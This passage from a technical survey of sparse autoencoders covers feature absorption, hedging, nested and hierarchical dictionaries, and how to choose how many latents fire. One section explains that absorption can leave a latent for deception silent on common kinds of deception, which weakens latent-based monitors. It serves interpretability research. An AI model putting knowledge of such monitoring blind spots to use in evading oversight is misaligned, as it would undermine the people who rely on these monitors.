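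Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by asking it for the word's first letter and setting latents to zero one at a time. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect.

Ordinary feature splitting causes less trouble than absorption. In another dictionary, one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Together they make a good detector for the letter. With absorption, the cases that the general latent misses are scattered among latents for individual words.

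### Why hierarchy causes it

Every token for "short" starts with S, so the feature specific to "short" never occurs without the general "starts with S" feature. Let $g$ be the direction for the general feature and $s$ the direction for what is specific to "short", where $g$ and $s$ are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is $g$ on other S words and $g+s$ on "short".

Chanin and colleagues consider a range of solutions, from no absorption ($\delta = 0$) to full absorption ($\delta = 1$):

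| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General | $g - \delta s$ | $g$ |
| Specific | $s$ | $s + \delta g$ |

On "short", the general latent's activation is $(g - \delta s)\cdot(g+s) = 1-\delta$, and the specific latent's is 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g + (s + \delta g) = g + s,$$

which is exact for every value of $\delta$. The sum of the two activations is $2-\delta$, so an L1 penalty favours more absorption. At $\delta = 1$ the general latent is off, which also lowers L0 by one.

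This calculation assumes that the specific latent's decoder direction can grow longer without penalty. If training fixes its length at 1, the total under full absorption is 1.41, the same as for any latent that combines two parts, and still less than 2.

Absorption doesn't require superposition or a shortage of latents. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the rarer feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction. The other two latents were unaffected. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, showed the same pattern on a slightly larger set of features.

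Firing frequency doesn't reveal the fault. Suppose a general feature is present on 4% of tokens and a specific one on 1%:

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent fires on | 4% of tokens | 3% of tokens |
| Specific latent fires on | 1% of tokens | 1% of tokens |
| Contribution to L0 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

With full absorption, the general latent misses a quarter of its cases. Its frequency of 3% is still unremarkable, and the specific latent's frequency is exactly right. We could tell that 3% is too low only if we already knew how often the general feature occurs.

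In practice, absorption is often partial. A single latent cannot accurately represent two strengths that vary separately. If the general feature's strength varies around 1 with a small variance $\sigma^2$, full absorption leaves an average squared error of about $\sigma^2/2$ on the shared tokens. Under an L0 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, full absorption lowers the loss only if $\lambda > \sigma^2/2$, so we should expect more absorption in sparser autoencoders.

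With an L1 penalty, the general latent can fire weakly to correct the error. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature's strength vary, its latent fired at only 0.22 on a token where both features had strength 1, and switched off when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Some absorption remained even when the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time. The general latent then fired at 0.67 on tokens with both features, compared with 1 when the general feature occurred alone.

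Some researchers use "absorption" for nearly the opposite problem. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, apply it to a general latent for fruit that replaces the specific latents for apple, banana and pear. If $k$ of the specific features are present at once, and each has a component of size $\alpha$ that the general direction lacks, they show that the single general latent is cheaper when

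$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

No penalty is large enough when only one specific feature is present. The formula therefore doesn't apply to "short", since each token is only one word.

### How common it is

First letters are convenient for measuring absorption because the right answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues used this procedure for each letter:

1. They trained a linear probe to recognise the letter from the model's activations.
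2. They found the latent that did this best, and added further latents as long as each raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. They collected test tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which all of these latents were silent.
4. On those tokens, they estimated how much each latent helped the model name the right letter. They counted a case of absorption if one latent had a much larger effect than any other and its direction was at least slightly aligned with the probe's.

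The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe got right.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 latents and smaller sets for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Width probably matters because a wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, and each of these can absorb the first letter. Latents in dictionaries with a low L0 missed many words but rarely fired on wrong ones. With a higher L0, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones, and no latent matched the linear probe.

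These rates are probably too low, because the test misses cases where the general latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the first letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, extended the measure to cover these cases and all layers.

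The absorption rate varies widely between dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) reports 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) reports 0.19 for the same layer and width at an L0 of 100, and below 0.01 for a BatchTopK dictionary for layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. All of these figures concern spelling, so they don't show how often absorption affects concepts such as deception or bias.

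### Nested dictionaries

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bussmann and colleagues named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders its latents and trains several dictionaries at once, each containing the first $m$ latents. Their largest experiments used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every size:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

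Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The full loss also includes a term to prevent dead latents. Common, general features tend to end up in the smallest dictionary, which has to reconstruct the input using only its own latents.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the smaller of two dictionaries contains the general latent and only the larger one also contains the specific latent. On a token with both features, with an L0 penalty at each size, the losses are:

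| | General latent fires | General latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the small dictionary | 1 | 2 |
| Error of the large dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents, counted at both sizes | 3 | 1 |
| Total loss | $1 + 3\lambda$ | $2 + \lambda$ |

Absorption now lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above ½. In an ordinary autoencoder, any positive $\lambda$ would be enough.

At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for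 female words still fired on "Lily".

The Matryoshka loss made reconstruction slightly worse (70% of variance explained, compared with 72%) and increased training time by about 50%. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who were otherwise pessimistic about sparse autoencoders, called the method an optimistic sign. Bolik and colleagues note that *Gemma Scope 2*, a major public release, already uses a Matryoshka loss.

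This protection applies only when the general latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the specific one. In the 65,536-latent example, more than half of the latents are in the outermost group, and no term in the loss requires a general latent in that group to work without the others. First letters are common features that probably end up in the inner dictionaries, so the method may protect rarer concepts less well than the spelling test suggests. The small inner dictionaries also encourage hedging, the mixing of correlated features into one latent.

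*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared autoencoder designs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, of which 10,880 belonged to hierarchies. No design recovered the features perfectly, but Matryoshka autoencoders came closest, despite poor reconstruction. At a low L0 they lost much of this advantage, apparently because many latents died.

### Building in the hierarchy

Matryoshka training encourages an order from general to specific, but it doesn't record which specific latents belong to which general ones. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds this relationship into the autoencoder. Each general latent has its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 sublatents, which runs only when the general latent is active and then selects one sublatent. For example, a general latent for marriage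 had sublatents for divorce and engagement. If the general latent did not fire on "divorce", its sublatent for divorce could not fire either.

On Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than an ordinary TopK autoencoder with the same number of general latents. It also had less absorption on the first-letter test, and absorption rose more slowly with width. Some of the improvement in reconstruction is expected, because each of the 32 active general latents can add a sublatent, giving up to 64 active units per token.

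General latents can still absorb one another because they are not arranged in a hierarchy. If "short" has its own general latent, that latent can absorb "starts with S". A strict tree also fits words poorly because each sublatent has only one parent, while "short" starts with S, is an adjective and describes size.

Researchers can also look for hierarchies after training by checking whether one latent fires only when another does. *Tree SAE* (Cao et al., 2026) shows that this test often pairs unrelated concepts, and adds a condition on how the latents contribute to the reconstruction. Absorption can also make the test miss related pairs, because the general latent may never fire at the same time as the specific one.

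### A penalty across tokens

Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary, flat dictionary and change the penalty. The usual sparsity penalties consider each token separately, so they reward any saving on "short". The new penalty, C²R, looks at a latent's activations across a whole batch of tokens. It finds the latent $j$ whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent $i$, and adds a term proportional to

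$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\lVert z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert z_j \rVert_2\right).$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of latent $i$'s activations over the batch, $\lVert z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions of latents $i$ and $j$, or zero if that is negative.

In the earlier example, a batch of 100 tokens contains four with the general feature, one of which also has the specific feature. With decoder directions of length 1, the possible penalties are:

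| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firings (L0) | 5 | 4 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 5 | 4.41 |
| Sum of the two norms | 3 | 3.15 |
| Sum of the two norms, multiplied by $\rho^2$ | 0 | 1.57 |

L0 and L1 favour absorption, while the new penalty favours separate latents. The norms alone would still reward mild absorption, up to $\delta \approx 0.37$ in this example. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee therefore holds only above a certain degree of absorption, which 88% of the absorption pairs they examined exceeded.

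They compared four designs at an L0 of 100. One of them, OrtSAE, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The prediction score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output when it replaces the original activations. A perfect score is 1.

| Design | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3-8B | Prediction score, Gemma | Dead latents, Gemma |
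|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 | 0.9621 | 0.06% |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 0.9597 | 0.10% |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 | 0.9615 | 4.61% |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.9628 | 0.90% |

C²R removed about two-thirds of the absorption on Gemma without lowering the prediction score, although it left more latents dead than BatchTopK did. Matryoshka removed about four-fifths but lowered the prediction score slightly. On Qwen3-8B, C²R's prediction score was also lower than BatchTopK's (0.9874 compared with 0.9889), and there was little absorption to remove. Jin and colleagues also warn that C²R may suppress distinct features that have similar directions. For someone who mainly wants general latents without gaps, Matryoshka still did better on two of the three models.

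### What a silent latent shows

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes latents unreliable for tracking behaviour such as bias or deception. In the 4% and 1% example, the general latent is inactive on 97% of tokens. Its concept is present on about 1% of those tokens, compared with 4% of all tokens. For many purposes, inactivity may therefore seem a good enough sign that the concept is absent.

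But absorption concentrates the misses in specific kinds of mention, so the latent could miss ten mentions in a row if they were all of one such kind. If it instead missed each mention independently with a probability of 25%, this would happen about once in a million times. The latent's inactivity throughout a long document is therefore much weaker evidence that the concept is absent than the average error rate implies.

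The gaps may also cover important cases, because a specific feature can absorb a general one only if it has its own latent, and common features tend to get latents first. A general latent for deception could therefore miss a common type of deception while still firing on unusual ones. Looking at more of the latent's strongest examples would not reveal this, because the missing type would not be among them. Sensitivity tests that imitate those examples would miss it too.

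Absorption also limits what we can change by editing a latent. If the "starts with S" latent is already at zero on "short", setting it to zero does nothing. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma reported by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. On some tokens this worked completely and on others it had no effect. Absorption probably explains some of the failures, though they did not test this.

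A safer check is to collect examples of the concept independently of the latent, covering as many specific kinds as possible, and see where the latent doesn't fire. The absorbing latents are hard to identify from their directions, since most have a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Measuring the whole reconstruction along the general direction would include their contributions. In the worked example, this gives 1 on every token where the general feature is present, including those where its latent doesn't fire. But with enough labelled examples to find that direction, a monitor could instead apply a linear probe to the original activations, which would also avoid the reconstruction error.

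## How many latents should fire at once

In the first-letter tests for absorption, latents missed many words when L0 was low and fired on more wrong words when it was high. Developers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off. A low L0 leaves a person fewer latents to read on each token, a high L0 makes the reconstruction more accurate, and any reasonable value in between seems acceptable. In *Sparse but Wrong*, however, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a network has some average number of features active at a time, and that an autoencoder whose L0 differs from that number learns wrong directions. Their argument extends earlier work on dictionaries with too few latents.

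### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

An autoencoder with fewer latents than the network has features must leave some features out. Ideally, each latent would represent one feature and ignore the missing ones. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that training instead produces hedging, in which the latent for one feature also picks up part of a missing feature correlated with it.

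In their simplest experiments, an autoencoder with a single latent reads activations made from two perpendicular features. In one version, feature 1 is present on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 occurs only together with it, in a fifth of those cases. So 20% of inputs contain feature 1 alone and 5% contain both. Suppose the latent's direction, used for both encoding and decoding, is at an angle $\theta$ from feature 1 towards feature 2. If both features have strength 1, the average squared error is

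$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

With $\theta = 0$, the latent represents feature 1 perfectly and the error is 0.05. A small tilt adds only about $\theta^2$ of error when feature 1 is alone, but removes about $2\theta$ when both features are present. The best angle is about 13 degrees, where the error is 0.038 and the latent contains 0.24 of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1, compared with about a quarter in the trained latent. Because feature 2 never occurs alone, the tilt causes no extra firings, so a stronger sparsity penalty did not help.

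Hedging depends on how the features are correlated:

| Feature 2 present when feature 1 is | Feature 2 present when feature 1 is not | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Feature 1 only |
| 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, unless the sparsity penalty was strong |
| 10% | 20% | Feature 1 *minus* some of feature 2 |

The decoder's constant offset explains the pattern. The offset can supply the average amount of feature 2 on inputs where the latent is silent. The latent then only has to correct for the difference when it fires. If it fires exactly when feature 1 is present, the best amount of feature 2 to include in its decoder direction is

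$$P(\text{feature 2} \mid \text{feature 1}) - P(\text{feature 2} \mid \text{no feature 1}),$$

which is zero for independent features and negative for features that tend to exclude each other. In the independent case, the offset did learn feature 2, at a strength of 0.2.

A second latent was enough for the autoencoder to recover both features when they were correlated but neither required the other. If one feature required the other, adding a second latent would lead to absorption. Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but creates more opportunities for absorption.

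To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, then trained both it and an unextended copy on another 250 million tokens. An old latent that had been hedging should lose the part of its direction that a new latent now represents. They measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two versions along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions. In one case they added a single latent, which fired on links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

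On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536. Some of what remained may not be hedging. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and both the new latents and ordinary drift during training probably tend to align with those directions, so random directions are a baseline that is easy to exceed even without hedging.

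The narrow inner dictionaries of Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. The two faults partly cancel, because hedging adds a specific feature to the encoder of a general latent and absorption subtracts it. To balance them, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each of five nested dictionaries 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary autoencoders and standard Matryoshka autoencoders, although one score was better with larger weights. A single set of weights cannot cancel the two faults for every latent.

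### When too few latents can fire

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still hedge if too few latents can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each contained some of the first feature, even though the researchers had started this autoencoder from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, these latents contained a negative amount of the first feature. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

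Negative mixing may be more troublesome than positive mixing, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter", which nobody would expect from its description. Steering a model with this latent would also push the model away from Harry Potter. The researchers suspect that this mixing partly explains why steering with latents often gives disappointing results.

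A larger experiment had 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 present at a time. An L0 of 11 gave the correct features, and L0s of 5 and 18 did not. At an L0 of 5, the researchers also measured the error of a dictionary they had built from the true directions:

| Dictionary, with an L0 of 5 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Trained, with mixed directions | 2.73 |
| Built from the true directions | 4.88 |

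The reconstruction loss therefore rewards the wrong dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved a general version of this result. Suppose an input contains features $i$ and $j$ at strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the limit on active latents leaves room only for latent $i$. A correct dictionary misses feature $j$ completely, leaving an error of $m_j^2$. If we add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to the direction of latent $i$ and rescale it to length 1, the error becomes

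$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j.$$

On inputs where both latents fire, or where feature $j$ is absent, the tilt adds an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. When $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the saving is larger than this error, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss. Training will move away from it wherever it starts.

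The proof also explains why too low an L0 damaged every latent in the larger experiment. This pressure arises whenever two features sometimes compete to have their latents fire, and when too few latents can fire, nearly every feature has such competitors. If L0 is too high, the latent for every feature present can fire, so no latent has to compensate for a missing feature. The autoencoder still has to use its spare firings, and at an L0 of 18 some latents became mixtures of features, but many were correct.

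The theorem predicts positive mixing whenever two features occur together, but the trained autoencoders showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. This is probably because the proof omits the decoder's offset. As in the single-latent experiments, an offset can supply the average of whatever is missing. Only departures from that average then cause latents to mix, and those departures depend on correlation.

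Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that persist after L0 is corrected. In the 50-feature model, the researchers moved L0 gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps, then trained for 5,000 more. Autoencoders that started at 20 recovered the correct features, but those that started at 2 still had many wrong ones at the end. Their mixed latents seem to be a local minimum that is hard to leave. *Llama Scope* lowers its number of active latents early in training, so it at least approaches its final value from above, which is the safer direction.

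### What reconstruction plots reward

Developers often compare autoencoder designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. In the 50-feature model, the dictionary of true directions had a higher curve than the trained autoencoders at every L0 below 11, so a training method that found exactly the right directions would look worse than those autoencoders in that range.

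The Matryoshka loss and the penalty on frequent latents both make reconstruction slightly worse at a given L0. This could mean either that the autoencoder has lost information or that it has stopped exploiting correlations, and the error alone cannot distinguish the two. That weakens a common argument against such changes to the training loss, which is that they increase reconstruction error. The error is still useful for measuring how much of the network's activity a dictionary leaves out.

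The forum post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* states the strongest form of this conclusion, that the only valid L0 is the true one. To apply this to a language model, we would need to know its true L0, but nobody has a list of the model's features to count.

### Estimating the correct value

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents contain part of the same extra feature, their decoder directions become more alike. For a dictionary of $M$ latents with decoder directions $d_i$, they calculate the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

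$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|.$$

When the features are perpendicular and each latent represents one of them, the cosine between any two latents is zero. If latents $i$ and $j$ also contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared direction, their cosine becomes $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. Developers can train autoencoders at several L0s and look for the L0 with the lowest average cosine. In the 50-feature model, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

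They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. On layer 7 of Llama, the measure had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0. In both models, it rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Detectors built from a few latents also did best at an L0 of about 200 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Better reconstruction could explain why the detectors improved as L0 rose towards 200, but not why they then got worse. On layer 12 of Gemma, the measure's minimum was at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

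Most of the public autoencoders the researchers checked have an L0 below 100, so they concluded that most autoencoders in use fire too few latents. The autoencoders in *Llama Scope*, *Qwen-Scope* and *Gemma Scope 2* also all have L0s below 200. The conclusion is plausible for them, but the direct evidence comes from a few layers of two small models, mostly at one dictionary width.

A higher L0 also looks worse by other criteria. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that interpretability scores weighted by firing frequency generally fell as L0 rose. Both results could be correct, because automated scores depend on when a latent fires. A latent for French poetry with a small negative Harry Potter component would still fire mostly on French poetry and could score well.

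The measure can detect widespread mixing but not a few hundred bad latents. Suppose 1% of the latents in a dictionary of 32,768 contain enough of a shared feature for any two of them to have a cosine of 0.25. Pairs of these latents make up only 0.01% of the dictionary's 537 million or so pairs, so they raise the average by at most 0.000025. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions already have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. The measure also misses mixing in which each latent contains a *different* extra feature, since those latents do not become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, alongside other tests where these exist.

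### Whether a network has one correct L0

The measure works best if the network's features are nearly perpendicular. The researchers relaxed this condition by squeezing the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so they all overlapped slightly, and the minimum stayed at roughly 11. But features in language models may overlap more systematically. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that strong correlations between contexts lead to dictionaries with highly similar directions. If Monday and Tuesday have similar directions in the network, a dictionary that represents both correctly will have a higher average cosine than one that omits Tuesday. The L0 with the lowest average cosine might then be one where the dictionary misses related features.

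The true L0 also depends on the dictionary's width. When the researchers trained autoencoders with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features were present at a time on average. The measure was lowest and the latents were cleanest near that value, but the latents still contained parts of the features that had no latent. So reaching the correct L0 for a dictionary does not remove hedging caused by too few latents. For a feature that varies continuously, such as colour, even the number of features present is unclear, because it depends on how many latents share the range.

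This dependence on width may also explain an apparent conflict with *Feature Hedging*, where a very low L0 increased hedging much less than a narrow dictionary did. That test measured how much existing latents changed when new ones were added, so it would not detect the mixing that a low L0 causes between features that already have their own latents.

Inputs also differ in how many features they contain. In the theorem, the pressure to mix arises whenever any input contains more features than the limit allows, even if the average input does not. If five independent features are each present on 40% of inputs, the average is two, but 32% of inputs contain three or more. A TopK autoencoder with exactly two latents per input would have the correct L0 but leave out features on nearly a third of inputs. BatchTopK, which all the main experiments used, can use fewer latents on simple inputs and more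 on complicated ones.

Some newer designs explicitly adjust the number of active latents for each input. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is and allows more latents for complex ones. *SoftSAE* (2026) trains a small network to predict a suitable number and adds a penalty when the expected number exceeds a budget. The developer still chooses that budget, and so still has to decide how many latents should fire on average.

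The best level of sparsity may also differ between latents. For Gemma autoencoders with L0s of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly ordinary activations lined up with each decoder direction. A clean direction should line up with few of them, giving a narrow peak around zero. The peak was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and narrow at 200. At 750 it was even narrower, but a second group of strong alignments appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too high for some latents and still too low for others. This could explain why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0.

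### Choosing the shortest description

An alternative is to stop looking for a true L0 and choose the dictionary that describes the activations most briefly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender must say which of the $M$ latents it is, which takes $\log_2 M$ bits, and how strongly it fires, which takes $B$ bits. The description length per token is then at most about

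$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M).$$

For GPT-2, with 7 bits for each strength, they compared a published autoencoder with two extremes:

| Code | Active units | Possible units | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 768 | 768 | 5,376 |
| Autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 13,993 |

The last figure seems too high. In the online discussion of *Interpretability as Compression*, a reader calculated that identifying the latent takes 1,999 bits, and one of the researchers replied that they had multiplied this by 7. The formula *adds* 7, which gives 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a much smaller margin. Its reconstruction is also imperfect, while the other two are exact.

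The principle penalizes extreme sparsity because a lower L0 usually requires a wider dictionary to reach the same accuracy. But a wider dictionary adds little to the description length. Doubling it from 32,768 to 65,536 latents raises the description of each active latent from 22 bits to 23, so the total description gets shorter if L0 falls by more than about 4%.

Description length is more useful for deciding when a combination deserves its own latent. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder can use one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. If we count only the bits needed to record which latents fire, the best choice depends on how often A and B coincide:

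| A and B together | L0, separate latents | L0, with a combined latent | Bits, separate latents | Bits, with a combined latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 3% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.938 | 0.926 |

Minimising L0 leads to the combined latent in both cases, but minimising description length does so only when the features are clearly correlated. If "the" is about as common in physics papers as elsewhere, minimising description length would keep "the" and physics as separate latents, as the semi-local ideal requires.

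Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The shortest description came from latents that resembled pen strokes, which many digits can share. Latents in sparser autoencoders resembled whole digits, and those in denser ones resembled small fragments. This gives some support to the idea that parts are the natural units, but handwritten digits are much simpler than text.

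In earlier work on language models, Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure based on the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but found that it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Autoencoders with L0s in the hundreds and low error could have less total information than sparser ones with higher error. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out that comparison by fixing the error in advance. But autoencoders of the same width and different L0s rarely have the same error, so, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, description length cannot be used to choose an L0 for a given width.

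Hedging creates a further problem. In the 50-feature model, the mixed dictionary reached an error of 2.73 with five active latents. The correct dictionary would need more than five to match it, so the mixed dictionary has the shorter description if we accept an error that large. The principle can favour the true features only if the permitted error is small, and nobody knows how small it must be for a language model.

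### Recovery of known features at a larger scale

The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* are more like a language model's activations. Besides hierarchies, they have correlations between features and features that occur at different frequencies. The 16,384 features have overlapping directions in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 are present at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with only 4,096 latents on these data, because dictionaries for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. They then scored how well each latent detected the feature closest to its decoder direction.

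No L0 between 15 and 45 gave correct latents. The best F1 score, from a Matryoshka autoencoder, was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information, but the autoencoders failed to separate it. All the features were linear directions by design, so non-linear features cannot explain the failure. The narrow dictionary makes some hedging inevitable, but the researchers regard that as part of the problem a good method should solve.

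The benchmark also confirmed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well with bad latents. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction of the five designs but recovered the features poorly. Increasing the overlap between features improved their reconstruction but made their latents worse, apparently because they were using accidental overlaps to fit the activations. Stronger correlations between features also improved reconstruction and slightly lowered F1 scores, as expected from the hedging account.

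As L0 rose, latents missed fewer of the inputs that contained their feature but fired on more that did not. So part of the supposed trade-off is real, even where the true features are known. Someone monitoring for a dangerous concept might accept false alarms and choose a higher L0, while someone naming latents from their examples might prefer a lower one. For most designs, the researchers settled on an L0 of 25. This is below the 34 features present on average, which is unsurprising because three-quarters of the features could not have a latent of their own. The best L0 for a language model could be quite different, because the researchers had to choose the features' frequencies, correlations and hierarchies themselves, and nobody knows what these are in a real model.
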